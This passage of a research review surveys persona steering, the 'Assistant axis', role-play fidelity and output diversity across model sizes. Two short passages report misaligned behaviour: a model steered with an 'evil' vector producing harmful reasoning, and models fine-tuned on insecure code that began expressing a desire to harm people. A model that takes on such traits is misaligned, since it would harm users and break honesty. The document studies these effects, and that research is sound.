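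These results suggest that finished models still contain many traits they rarely show. But the researchers tested no base models, so they couldn't measure what tuning had added or suppressed. They also found that steering affects departures from the defaults more than the defaults themselves, but this is partly a result of the method. A trait that already scores 95 can't gain more than 5 points, and a trait is classified as a default only if steering raises its score little. The researchers didn't systematically steer against the defaults, which would show whether the models could become less patient or less trustworthy.

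The two models differed most in general personality traits. Qwen3-8B had 16 steerable traits and gpt-oss-20b had seven, which might reflect stronger tuning in gpt-oss-20b. But the models also differ in size, design and training data, and gpt-oss-20b judged both models' answers, including its own.

A model that resists steering towards a trait may still have it. The researchers obtained an "evil" vector from a version of gpt-oss-20b that someone else had fine-tuned to ignore honesty and consent. When they added this vector to the original model, its average score for evil reached 62, with a standard deviation of 44. The scores varied so much partly because the model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was heading towards harmful content, then changed course. This points to unwillingness rather than inability, since the model could produce the behaviour.

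### The Assistant as one character among many

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes a theory that would explain why finished models still contain so many unused traits. To predict human text, a base model has to learn how many different people and fictional characters speak and behave. Alignment tuning then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. Tuning would change which character appears by default without necessarily erasing the others.

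The theory treats each training example as evidence about what kind of character would give that answer. This could explain why, in earlier research, models trained to write insecure code also began to express a desire to harm people, since someone who secretly adds security flaws is probably malicious. Training on the same answers didn't have this broad effect when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, because writing it then suggested obedience instead of malice.

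By the same reasoning, training a model to play villains on request should improve its acting without making it a worse assistant. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. Tang and colleagues' results don't fit this prediction well. Training on more villain dialogues lowered safety scores, even though the dialogues came from a role-play dataset that identifies the characters. The fictional setting may not have been clear enough, or playing a role may affect the Assistant more than the theory predicts.

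Evidence from inside the models suggests that tuning reuses most of what the base model learned. Programs that split a base model's activations into recognisable concepts usually work well on the tuned version too, and one earlier study found that fewer than 1% of such concepts were specific to the tuned model. Marks and colleagues warn that reused concepts may be easier to find, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

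If tuning only selected a character, it should have little effect on text outside the Assistant's answers, and often it does have little effect. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat format, it continued the text as part of a computer file, much as a base model might. But Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a user's message about a coin toss, where heads meant a task the model tends to prefer and tails meant a harmful one. It wrote heads 88% of the time and tails 1%. Over many versions of this test, the base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

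In the coin toss, some of the Assistant's preferences affected text in the user's voice, which is a reason to doubt that tuning leaves every other character unchanged. Marks and colleagues consider several explanations, including that the Assistant's traits affect everything the model writes. They are also unsure how much of an AI system's behaviour the theory can explain, especially as companies do more training after the base stage.

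*The Assistant Axis* compares the Assistant, a model's default character, with other characters. The researchers had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, answering 240 questions under five prompts for each role. They averaged the activations for each role and looked for the directions along which roles differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional ones, such as reviewers and consultants. The Assistant was almost at the professional end, but much nearer the middle on the other major directions.

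The Assistant axis is the difference between a model's average activations when it plays its default character, the Assistant, and when it plays other roles. Steering models away from the Assistant made them take on roles more completely. When prompted to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen3 32B normally replied that it was Qwen, a language model. After moderate steering, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

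The axis probably exists before tuning. When the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B processed the same role-play answers, their main directions were nearly the same. The tuned model wrote those answers, so the result shows that the base model can distinguish the characters but doesn't show whether it would play them equally well.

In a second test, the researchers added the axis to two base models as they completed sentences such as "My job is to". Completions from both models then included more supportive professions and fewer religious purposes. The Llama model's completions also mentioned being creative, curious or open-minded less often. In that model, becoming more like the Assistant may involve some loss of openness even without tuning.

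Tuning seems to keep the finished models only loosely tied to the Assistant character. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed close to it when helping with code or writing, but moved away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Requests for a particular authorial voice also moved them away. The user's latest message predicted fairly well how close the model was to the Assistant, so ordinary conversation can bring out other characters without access to the model's activations.

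The researchers also tried to keep models near the Assistant by preventing their activations from falling below a typical value on the axis. This cut harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Since steering models away from the Assistant helps them take on roles, this restriction could make them worse at role-play. These tests wouldn't detect that, because none of them measures role-play or fiction.

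### Whether a model can sustain a steered trait

Steering can make a trait appear without making the model good at expressing it. The 53-trait audit scored how strongly a trait appeared in single answers, not whether a reader would enjoy the character over a whole story, so a model with a high hyperbole score isn't necessarily a good comic writer. Steering gpt-oss-20b towards humour lowered its humour score by 27 points.

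Strong steering can also replace the requested character with a different one. When the researchers pushed Qwen3 32B further from the Assistant, it stopped playing Alex Carter and became "C-17", who prayed to the god of the code. At high strengths, Llama and Gemma shifted towards mystical, poetic prose, whatever role the prompt had given them. Steering can also reduce general ability. When Anthropic steered models against bad traits after training, the traits weakened, but the models also did worse on MMLU, the set of exam questions.

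A believable character also needs several traits at once. The audit tested all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B. In 64 pairs, both traits remained strong. In 67, one trait dominated, and in the other 40, both fell more than 20 points below the level they reached alone. All 40 failures involved two traits that the model didn't show by default, such as evil with sarcasm or anger. This could be a serious problem for villains, who often combine several such traits. But the audit applied both vectors at full strength, so some failures may come from too much steering rather than a conflict between the traits.

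Jun and colleagues' decoding experiment is the best evidence that a model can sustain a suppressed character, because the scenes run for 18 turns and the judge compares each portrayal with a full character profile. But even with the decoding adjustment, immoral characters scored only 14 out of 100 for fidelity in Qwen3-8B and 24 in Mistral Small. Moral characters scored 14 and 26 with the same adjustment, so most of the remaining weakness seems to be in sustained role-play generally rather than in playing villains.

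## Small and large models: variety across repeated answers

In several studies, small models repeat themselves less than large ones when they answer the same prompt many times, which is the opposite of what we would expect if small size narrowed what a model can express. But many of their extra answers are poor. Whether small models still give more varied answers once researchers discount the poor ones depends on the task, the number of samples and how each study scores quality.

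### Counting distinct answers

The best-known evidence comes from NoveltyBench, which counts only differences that would matter to a user. Zhang and colleagues tested 20 tuned models on 1,100 prompts. They wrote 100 of the prompts themselves, asking for things like a riddle or a capital city in Africa, and took the rest from real conversations with ChatGPT. They drew ten answers per prompt at temperature 1.0. In both families with published sizes, the smallest model gave the most distinct answers:

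| Model | Utility | Distinct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.63 | 5.66 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.93 | 3.25 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.77 | 3.03 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.81 | 6.74 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.24 | 5.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.76 | 5.24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.87 | 2.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.39 | 3.20 |

Utility measures quality as well as variety. A reward model scores each answer from 1 to 10, but an answer that repeats an earlier one gets zero. Each answer counts 0.8 times as much as the one before it, on the assumption that a user has an 80% chance of asking for another.

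Llama 3.2 1B gave the most distinct answers of all 20 models but had the lowest utility in its family. Gemma 2 2B had the highest utility of all 20. The reward model is a version of Gemma 2 27B, so it may give Gemma-style answers higher scores, but that wouldn't explain why the 2B model had higher utility than the 27B one.

Larger models didn't always give fewer distinct answers. Llama 3.1 405B gave more than Llama 3.3 70B, and GPT-4o gave slightly more than GPT-4o mini (2.88 against 2.65).

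Small models also gave the most varied answers in a study of factual claims. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 models about 155 topics, with 200 differently worded prompts per topic. They used another model to split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million separate claims, then grouped claims that imply each other. They reduced the samples so that each covered about the same estimated share of the claims its model would make. They then scored each sample by its effective number of distinct claims, calculated from entropy as for the 1.84 metaphors in the river and thief example.

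Their statistical model puts the effective number of claims per topic at about 1,130 for small models (mostly up to 8 billion parameters), 910 for medium ones and 724 for large ones (27 billion or more). The figure for small models is 56% higher than for large ones.

Wright and colleagues didn't check accuracy, so some of those extra claims may be false. They give "Claude Shannon is the father of quantum theory" as an example of a claim that differs from the correct one about information theory, and their score would count both towards a model's variety. They suggest that large models memorise more and therefore concentrate on the same material, but the same pattern would appear if small models made more mistakes. The difference between sizes also disappeared when they used embeddings to compare whole answers. And since every prompt on a topic was worded differently, the result combines variety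 across repeated samples with how much a model's answers change with the wording.

### Raw and effective variety

A small model can be more varied than a large one and still be less useful. In an invented example, two models each give ten plot ideas for a story. The small model produces eight distinct ideas, three of them good, and the large one produces four, all good. The small model has more raw variety, but the large one has more effective diversity, which counts only the distinct ideas that are good.

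Other measures give partial credit for poor ideas. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use "diversity coverage", which adds up the quality scores of the distinct answers and divides by the highest possible total. Suppose a judge gives each good idea 8 out of 10 and each poor one 2, and that the small model gives two of its poor ideas twice, while the large model gives its four ideas four, three, two and one times.

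| Measure | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct ideas | 8 | 4 |
| Distinct good ideas | 3 | 4 |
| Diversity coverage | 34% | 32% |
| NoveltyBench utility, averaged over all orders | 3.6 | 4.6 |

The small model narrowly wins on diversity coverage because its five poor ideas together add more to the score than one good idea does. If the judge rated each poor idea 1 instead of 2, the small model would lose by 29% to 32%. The large model scores higher on utility because a user who stops early has probably already seen good ideas from it.

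In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 2 7B with 70B and Llama 3.1 8B with 70B, matching the prompt format and type of tuning within each pair. The models wrote stories from 100 prompts, and GPT-4.1 mini judged the stories' quality and how much they overlapped. The larger models had more effective diversity, which takes quality into account, by about half a standard deviation. When the researchers ignored quality, the larger models' stories were slightly less varied, by 0.2 standard deviations, so their advantage came from writing better stories.

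The models also wrote 32 programs for each of 108 tasks. Each task described only the input, so a program could do anything with it. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned an output on every test, and two valid programs counted as the same if all their outputs matched. Larger models again showed more variety, but by only a quarter of a standard deviation, and among preference-tuned models the difference wasn't statistically significant.

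As written, the formula for programs also treats a valid program and a broken one as completely different, so broken programs can raise a model's score. A model whose ten answers are five copies of one working program and five broken programs would score 25/45, or 0.56, while a model that writes the same working program ten times would score 0. The formula for stories avoids this problem because it multiplies the difference between two stories by both of their quality scores.

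Shypula and colleagues found the same split between raw and effective variety when they compared types of tuning. Preference-tuned models had more effective diversity than base models or models trained only with SFT, in both programs and stories. But among valid programs, those from preference-tuned models resembled each other more than those from SFT models did. The preference-tuned models still produced more distinct working programs because far more of their programs worked. A user who can discard failures may therefore get more useful variety from a preference-tuned model.

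The paper also reports that small models, down to about 500 million parameters, are the most efficient at producing distinct programs. It measures efficiency as effective diversity divided by the number of parameters. A 70-billion-parameter model would therefore need 140 times the effective diversity of a 500-million-parameter model to be equally efficient. The finding is useful to someone generating training data on a budget, but it doesn't mean that the small model's programs are more varied.

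### Why the molecules are different

In the invented example, the large model has higher effective diversity because most of the small model's extra ideas are bad. In a study of molecule design, however, the small models' answers were still more varied after the researchers removed every failure, so bad answers don't explain that difference.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?*, asked models for molecules with a particular property, such as being easy to synthesise or able to enter the brain from the blood. They drew 100 molecules in each of five runs at temperature 1.0. They calculated the share of molecules that were chemically valid, had the requested property, were absent from a reference collection and did not duplicate others in the run. Averaged over four properties, this share was 0.394 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.126 for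 the 70B version. For the earlier Llama 3 models, it was 0.556 for 8B and 0.205 for 70B.

The 8B version of Llama 3.1 succeeded 76% of the time on these four tasks, so most of its varied outputs were usable molecules. The 70B version succeeded 97% of the time, but only 15% of its valid molecules were distinct, compared with 58% for the 8B. The gain in reliability was too small to offset the repetition.

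The final score is the success rate multiplied by the share of successes that are new and distinct, so a large model wins only if its success rate rises by a larger factor than its share of distinct successes falls. Three of the Llama 3.1 results show how this depends on the difficulty of the task:

| Requested property | Success rate, 8B | Success rate, 70B | New and distinct among successes, 8B | New and distinct among successes, 70B | Final score, 8B | Final score, 70B |
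|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to synthesise | 86% | 100% | 37% | 6% | 32% | 6% |
| Similar to known drugs | 50% | 92% | 71% | 18% | 35% | 17% |
| LogP of about 3 | 14% | 68% | 93% | 53% | 13% | 36% |

LogP measures whether a molecule dissolves more readily in fat or in water. The 8B model rarely hit a LogP target of 3, so the 70B model had much greater effective diversity on that task, even though it repeated itself more. The headline averages leave out the LogP tasks and include only properties that both models could usually achieve. They therefore show only that a small model can have greater effective diversity than a large one when the task is easy enough for it.

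A model can also become more repetitive as it becomes more reliable, even if its size stays the same. Tao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 ten examples of molecules that bind to a dopamine receptor. Its success rate rose from 15% to 54%, but the share of molecules that were successful, new and distinct rose only from 15% to 19%.

A higher temperature might have recovered some of the 70B models' variety. On the synthesis task, raising Llama 3 8B's temperature from 0.25 to 1.0 increased variety without lowering its success rate, which began to fall only at temperatures above 1.0. The researchers didn't repeat this test on a 70B model. Since the 70B models almost always succeeded at this task, they could probably have tolerated more randomness than the 8B ones.

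The comparison also depends on the number of samples. A large model might always succeed but choose among only six equally likely answers, while a small model succeeds half the time and never repeats itself. In ten answers, each gives about five distinct good ones. In 100 answers, the small model gives about 50 and the large one only 6. Tao and colleagues' runs of 100 molecules therefore penalise repetition much more heavily than NoveltyBench's ten answers. A novelist who wants three plot ideas might not notice the difference, but a chemist who wants hundreds of candidates would.

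### Lists of answers and single steps

Liu and colleagues found no consistent advantage for any size. They collected 50 answers to each question from 18 models in the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families. On 92 of the questions that Zhang and colleagues had written, medium-sized models did best within their families: Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B. On questions from real ChatGPT conversations, however, OLMo-2 1B had the highest diversity coverage of all 18 models. The four OLMo-2 models show how quality and variety offset each other:

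| Model | Distinct answers out of 50 | Average quality out of 10 | Diversity coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 42.6 | 3.0 | 23.8% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 33.8 | 3.7 | 22.3% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 29.4 | 4.2 | 21.8% |
| OLMo-2 32B | 30.4 | 4.3 | 23.2% |

The 1B and 32B models differ by less than a percentage point in coverage, but a user would find them very different. The 1B model also had higher coverage than GPT-5.4, which reached 21.1% with 27.0 distinct answers of average quality 4.7. As in the invented example, many weak answers can outweigh fewer good ones under this measure. Setting a minimum quality standard could change the models' ranking.

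Liu and colleagues asked each model to list all the answers it could think of, repeating the request until they had 50, so these results also measure something slightly different from variety across separate answers. A model writing a list has its earlier answers in context and can avoid repeating them. When the researchers asked for one answer at a time, the number of distinct answers fell from 27.8 to 13.7 for a model chosen at random, while average quality rose from 3.7 to 4.9. Models that repeat themselves across separate answers can therefore often supply alternatives when asked, though the alternatives tend to get worse as the list goes on.

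Which model was best also varied greatly from question to question. Using OLMo-2 1B for every real user question gave a coverage of 23.8%, but choosing the best of the 18 models for each question would have given 33.0%. A program that Liu and colleagues trained to predict the best model reached 26.3%. If size determined variety, always choosing a model of the right size would come much closer to 33.0%.

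Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, found that model size had almost no effect on variety. Models attempted 300 practical problems that called for unusual uses of everyday objects. At each step of a solution, the researchers drew ten possible next steps, grouped those with the same meaning and calculated the entropy of the groups. The average entropy was 2.13 for Llama 3.1 8B and 2.08 for the 405B version, while the score for feasible solutions rose from 0.25 to 0.66.

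This would fit the view that larger models become more capable without losing or gaining variety, but the test may have been unable to detect a difference. With natural logarithms, the highest possible entropy for ten samples is 2.30, and the two averages correspond to about 8.4 and 8.0 distinct ideas out of ten. Both models were close to the maximum, so a test with more samples might show a difference between them.

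### Size, recipe and distillation

Most of these studies compare finished assistants, so models that differ in size also differ in training. For example, the Llama models in NoveltyBench come from three releases. The two small models that did best there, Llama 3.2 1B on distinct answers and Gemma 2 2B on utility, both learned partly from larger models through distillation. This is evidence that distillation doesn't always reduce the number of distinct answers a model gives, but the variety of these two models may come from their training rather than their size.

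Models of the same size can differ a lot. Llama 3 8B scored 0.556 on the four molecule tasks, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.394. Wright and colleagues found that the variety of claims had risen over time in every family except Qwen, with especially large gains in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. Adding search results to the prompt raised the effective number of claims by about 656, three times the difference between small and medium models.

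In a 2024 study that is now mainly of historical interest, researchers fine-tuned BART, a small model from 2019, to write short film synopses and compared it with GPT-4o. GPT-4o wrote more coherently, but BART more often produced surprising combinations of ideas. The study shows that a small specialized model can surpass a much larger general one in this respect, but it provides little evidence about the effect of size, because GPT-4o had no equivalent fine-tuning and the two models differ in almost every other way.

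The same tuning may also affect small and large models differently, since the stage that narrowed output the most wasn't the same in OLMo-2 7B and 13B. Shypula and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing base models of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The larger base models' stories had more effective diversity, by more than three standard deviations. Their programs were also more varied, by 0.8 standard deviations, when measured by embedding distance, which ignores quality. The difference in programs disappeared among the tuned models.

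This evidence is limited because it covers only two model families, and the larger base models' stories were, if anything, less varied when quality was ignored. But the result for programs shows that a larger model doesn't necessarily have less raw variety. Some of the repetition in large assistants may therefore come from their tuning instead of their size.

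## Small and large models: how far they can be steered

Small models often vary more than large ones across repeated answers, but that doesn't help a user who wants one particular voice. For that user, it matters how much a request can change the model's writing and whether the result matches the request. Larger models usually do better on tests of this, although part of their advantage comes from following the request more reliably rather than from having more voices available.

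### Political personas at eight sizes

In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues gave the Political Compass Test to four sizes of Gemma 3 (1 to 27 billion parameters) and four of Qwen3 (4 to 32 billion). The test has 62 statements, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It places a respondent on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian, both from −10 to +10. The models answered with no persona and with five personas: centrist, left-libertarian, left-authoritarian, right-libertarian and right-authoritarian.

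For each persona, the researchers sampled 300 combinations of language, wording, answer format and other details. In the main test, they calculated an expected score from the probability that each model assigned to the four answer labels, without having the model write anything. They also reversed the order of the answers and labels, so a model that guesses at random or always picks the first option averages zero on both scales.

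The personas' scores were further apart in larger models, most clearly in Gemma. On the economic scale, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model scored −2.73 with no persona, +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire and −7.42 as a Marxist, a span of more than 14 of the scale's 20 points. The smallest Gemma model stayed near zero whichever persona it had.

The table shows how often each model's most likely answer moved it in the requested direction. Chance is 50%.

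| Persona and scale | Gemma 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B | Qwen 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian left, social | 50% | 63% | 89% | 94% | 63% | 72% | 82% | 89% |
| Authoritarian right, social | 50% | 53% | 76% | 81% | 56% | 59% | 66% | 75% |
| Authoritarian left, economic | 50% | 58% | 84% | 89% | 61% | 68% | 77% | 83% |
| Authoritarian left, social | 50% | 48% | 47% | 53% | 50% | 46% | 44% | 46% |

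The smallest model's position is near zero because its extreme answers cancelled out. About 80% of its answers were "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", but only half of those pointed in the requested direction.

Some prompts gave the persona a short political label, and others described its principles in several sentences. The longer descriptions pushed larger models further towards the economic extremes but made no difference in models with fewer than 8 billion parameters.

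Because each family has only four sizes, Debevc and colleagues describe the trend as a pattern in these models, not a general scaling law. The trend also depends on the direction of steering. As the models grew, they followed the "left" half of the authoritarian-left persona more closely, but not the "authoritarian" half. Gemma 3 27B, for example, rejected "an eye for an eye" in favour of rehabilitation when playing this persona. Refusals don't explain this failure, since a search for refusal phrases found them in only 0.04% of the written answers to the social questions. Safety tuning could be responsible, but so could a shortage of views like the persona's in the training data or the way the test scores its questions.

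### Many personas and few characters

A model that can play both a Marxist and a free-marketeer may still be unable to play the many people in between. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,144 invented people, each defined by 26 attributes such as age, country, politics and hobbies. Eight models answered a 44-question personality test as each person, and the researchers compared the models' answers with those of 2,058 real Americans.

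In seven of the eight models, the personas clustered more tightly than the human respondents did. Adding more personas barely helped. The researchers used coverage to measure how much of the human range each model reached. They drew a sphere around each human respondent, just large enough to include a fixed number of that person's nearest neighbours, and calculated the share of spheres that contained at least one persona.

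| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the human range | 80% | 64% |
| Correlation between assigned and measured traits | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Gap between "high" and "low" personas, in standard deviations | 4.2 | 13.7 |
| Effective number of answers per moral question, out of 5 | 1.20 | 1.83 |

The smaller model, Qwen3-4B, has the wider range by coverage, but some of that breadth may be noise, since it followed the assigned traits less closely. Coverage does not depend on which persona gave which answers. If we shuffled the completed questionnaires, so that a shy accountant received an extrovert's answers, it would stay the same. Coverage also showed no steady trend with size. Qwen3-30B, which uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, covered 44%.

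The 32B model followed the assigned traits better but exaggerated them. Psychologists would call a gap of two standard deviations between groups of people huge, and this model's gap was nearly seven times that. Every model whose correlation exceeded 0.9 had a gap above six standard deviations. The wide separation in the political study may partly reflect the same exaggeration, so it is better evidence that large models can take opposite positions than that they can play many different people.

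The smaller model had a much narrower range on 131 moral questions. An effective number of 1.20 is equivalent to 91% of the personas choosing one answer and 9% another. With Qwen3-4B, all 1,144 personas gave the same answer on 17 of the questions. A model's range on one kind of question therefore poorly predicts its range on another.

Extra training for role-play narrowed the range further. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on literary characters covered 16% of the human range, down from 47%, and chose the neutral midpoint for 84% of its answers. Similar training lowered Qwen3-32B's coverage from 64% to 56%, and a related version also trained with reinforcement learning covered only 38%. Model size stayed the same in each case, and two of the three drops were larger than the gap in coverage between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B. Xiao and colleagues tested no base models, so their results can't show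 how much of the clustering came from the original alignment tuning.

### Imitating ordinary writers

Style imitation is closer to what people usually mean by voice, and the difference between model tiers can be very small on this task. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) gave models five samples of a person's writing and a summary of what to write next. The samples came from more than 400 writers of emails, news articles, forum posts and blogs. A program trained to recognise these writers then listed the five most likely to have written each imitation.

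| Correct author among the top five | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Emails, with samples | 59.7% | 56.5% |
| Forum posts, with samples | 27.1% | 26.3% |
| Blogs, with samples | 39.4% | 38.5% |
| Blogs, summary only | 17.2% | 16.1% |

On blogs, the writing samples raised both models' scores by about 22 percentage points, so the models were about equally steerable by this measure. Both still scored far below the real authors, whose own posts the program recognised 95.5% of the time. Giving models more than a few samples made little difference. OpenAI hasn't published the two models' sizes, and the models may share much of their tuning, which could limit both in the same way.

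Newer models still struggle to imitate individual authors. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested six models on imitating 100 Amazon reviewers, and most did poorly. Gemini 3 Pro appeared to do best, but it copied sentences and phrases from the samples far more than human authors repeat themselves. High scores for style can therefore come from copying, which wouldn't help a user who wants new writing in the same voice. The study didn't compare different sizes of the same model.

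### Having a voice and using it

As with villains, a low steering score may mean only that a model seldom produces a character it is able to produce. Suppose two models both score −1 by default on the economic scale and +7 whenever they adopt a free-market persona. If the large model adopts it 90% of the time and the small one 30%, their average scores are 6.2 and 1.4. The small model appears to have a much narrower range, although both can reach +7.

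An experiment with models that process images suggests that this happens in practice. In *Persona Lenses*, Shin (2026) asked Qwen3-VL to predict where a particular person would look on a web page. Each person came in two versions, one passionate about a subject and the other averse to it. The predicted share of time spent on the sports section differed between the two versions by 0.076 for the 4B model and 0.296 for the 32B model. The difference rose from 0.039 to 0.196 for fashion and from 0.019 to 0.308 for finance.

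When the 4B model first wrote a short note about what the person would look at, its results came close to those of the 32B model without a note. Much of the difference between the two sizes therefore seems to come from how well they apply the persona. With the note, however, the 4B model also began to respond to irrelevant details, such as an interest in knitting. The note may have worked because it applied the persona to the page in question. Debevc and colleagues' longer descriptions, which failed, left the model to make that connection itself.

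A model's questionnaire scores can also change without its voice changing. In a separate English-only test, Debevc and colleagues had the models write an answer before choosing an option. When both the text and the choice were clear, they matched 95% of the time, or 75% for Gemma 3 1B, so the position in the text usually changes with the score. But a model could argue for Marxism and for free markets in the same polite, tidy paragraphs. Automated judges agreed on which side the answers took but not on how faithful they were to the persona. Personas also had little effect when the models classified hate speech.

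A stronger response to a persona isn't always more accurate. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, studied seven pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, before and after tuning. They changed one attribute of a persona at a time and measured how much the model's answers shifted. The average shift after tuning was between 0.76 and 4.96 times the shift before it, so tuning can make a model either less or more responsive to personas. In a comparison with human surveys, the tuned model was always the more responsive of the pair, but it sometimes matched people's answers less well. Adjusting the temperature removed most of that disadvantage but didn't correct mistakes about which groups agree more with a statement.

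### Breadth for focus

The available size comparisons don't show that small models trade breadth for focus. Small models usually do worse than their larger relatives both on range and on more focused skills, such as staying in character, completing a narrow task or answering consistently. Sometimes they nearly match the larger models on the narrower part of a task.

The most direct evidence comes from Feng, Dou and Kong (2025), in *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability*, who ran several model families on six role-play benchmarks. Larger models generally did better on five of them, but the gains were modest and uneven. One benchmark, CharacterEval, uses 77 characters and Chinese dialogue. A reward model rates the responses on 12 qualities, including consistency and diversity of expression:

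| Model | Consistency | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.83 | 1.19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.27 | 1.60 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 3.64 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.67 | 1.25 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.38 | 1.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.31 | 2.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.43 | 1.85 |

In Qwen2.5, the smallest model is worst on both consistency and diversity, and the 72B model is far better on both. In Gemma 2, size improves consistency and leaves diversity unchanged. The two Llama models show a trade-off in the opposite direction from the claim: the larger one is slightly more consistent and less diverse. These two models come from different releases, so size may not be the reason. The diversity rating measures how varied the expression is, not how many characters a model can play.

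The pattern is similar for longer stories. *When Stories Evolve* (2026) tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 as storytellers in simulated worlds. On the fitted trend, each doubling of model size added 6.6 points for consistency and 4.0 for richness, although neither score rose from each size to the next without exception.

Small models don't seem to be better than large ones at narrow tasks, or more stable. In *CroissantMiner* (2026), Qwen3 models extracted descriptions of datasets from research papers. On fields with tightly constrained answers, the 4B model scored 0.586 and the 32B model 0.615. On long-form fields, the scores were 0.272 and 0.484. The small model scored lower on both, although the much smaller gap on constrained fields could look like specialisation. *JudgeSense* (2026) used three sizes of Qwen3 to evaluate text and found that size didn't predict how stable their judgments were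 when the instructions were reworded.

The closest evidence that small models are more focused comes from Xiao and colleagues, who had each model write a self-introduction three times for every persona. Differences between personas accounted for 51% of the variation in Qwen3-4B's language, compared with 34% for Qwen3-32B, so the smaller model kept each persona's voice steadier relative to the differences between personas. But its introductions followed a rigid template and mentioned fewer of the five attributes the researchers checked (62% against 69%), so this steadiness looks more like repetition than a more clearly defined character.

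Large models can break character. In *Role-Playing Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o often answered direct questions when it should have stayed in character, including when it played a reclusive Russian monk in the year 1125. A small model might play the monk more convincingly, but only because it couldn't answer the questions. The study's small model, Llama 3.2 1B, was generally weaker than GPT-4o and came from a different model family.

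Training can make a small model more focused. *Character-R1* (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve role-play and raised the average score of Llama 3.2 3B from 3.681 to 3.800, above the 3.726 of an untrained Qwen2.5 7B. The same method raised the 7B model to 3.832, so the benefit wasn't limited to the smaller model. The averages don't show whether either model became worse at other kinds of writing, so it's unclear whether the gain in focus reduced their breadth.

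## Released models: tiers, voices and users' reports

People who say that a model has lost its personality, or that a cheaper one never had much, are usually talking about commercial products. Companies rarely publish the size or training data of these products, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of either. Comparisons can still show how much default character varies between products and whether it varies by tier.

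### How three Claude models differ

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, sampled 309,815 conversations on Claude.ai with Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. In each, the user gave Claude a subjective task, with no single right answer. The sample covered 20 languages, with about 5,000 conversations per model in each language.

The researchers started with 3,307 values that earlier work had found in Claude's answers and merged similar ones by hand into 339. Claude then marked each value as present or absent in every conversation. Answers that showed warmth often showed encouragement too, but less often showed rigor or accuracy, so the researchers could place these values on an axis from warmth to rigor. A conversation is placed closer to the end whose values appear more in it.

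They built four axes in this way and averaged each model's positions on them, adjusting for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. The table shows the averages for three axes, in standard deviations from the mean of all conversations. Deference means accommodating what the user wants, and caution means guarding against harm. Depth means explaining fully, and brevity means doing only what the user asked.

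| Axis | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | 0.14 towards deference | 0.09 towards deference | 0.24 towards caution |
| Warmth or rigor | 0.17 towards warmth | 0.10 towards rigor | no figure |
| Depth or brevity | 0.14 towards brevity | 0.08 towards brevity | 0.23 towards depth |

On the fourth axis, Opus 4.7 leaned towards being candid about its limitations and Opus 4.6 towards carrying out tasks confidently, but Anthropic gives no figures. Sonnet 4.6 joked and offered comfort more often, while Opus 4.7 more often challenged users' assumptions and warned them of risks they hadn't asked about.

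The two Opus models differ by 0.33 standard deviations on deference and caution and by 0.31 on depth and brevity. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 differ by only 0.05 and 0.06 on the same axes. On these two axes, Claude's default character changed several times as much with a new release in the same tier as with a change of tier.

On warmth and rigor, tier probably matters more. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 are 0.27 apart. Each model contributed about the same number of conversations, so the three distances from the overall mean should sum to roughly zero, as they do on the other two axes. That would put Opus 4.7 about 0.07 towards rigor, only 0.03 less than Opus 4.6. Anthropic, however, describes Opus 4.7 as leaning most towards rigor. The adjustments for task and topic might explain the mismatch.

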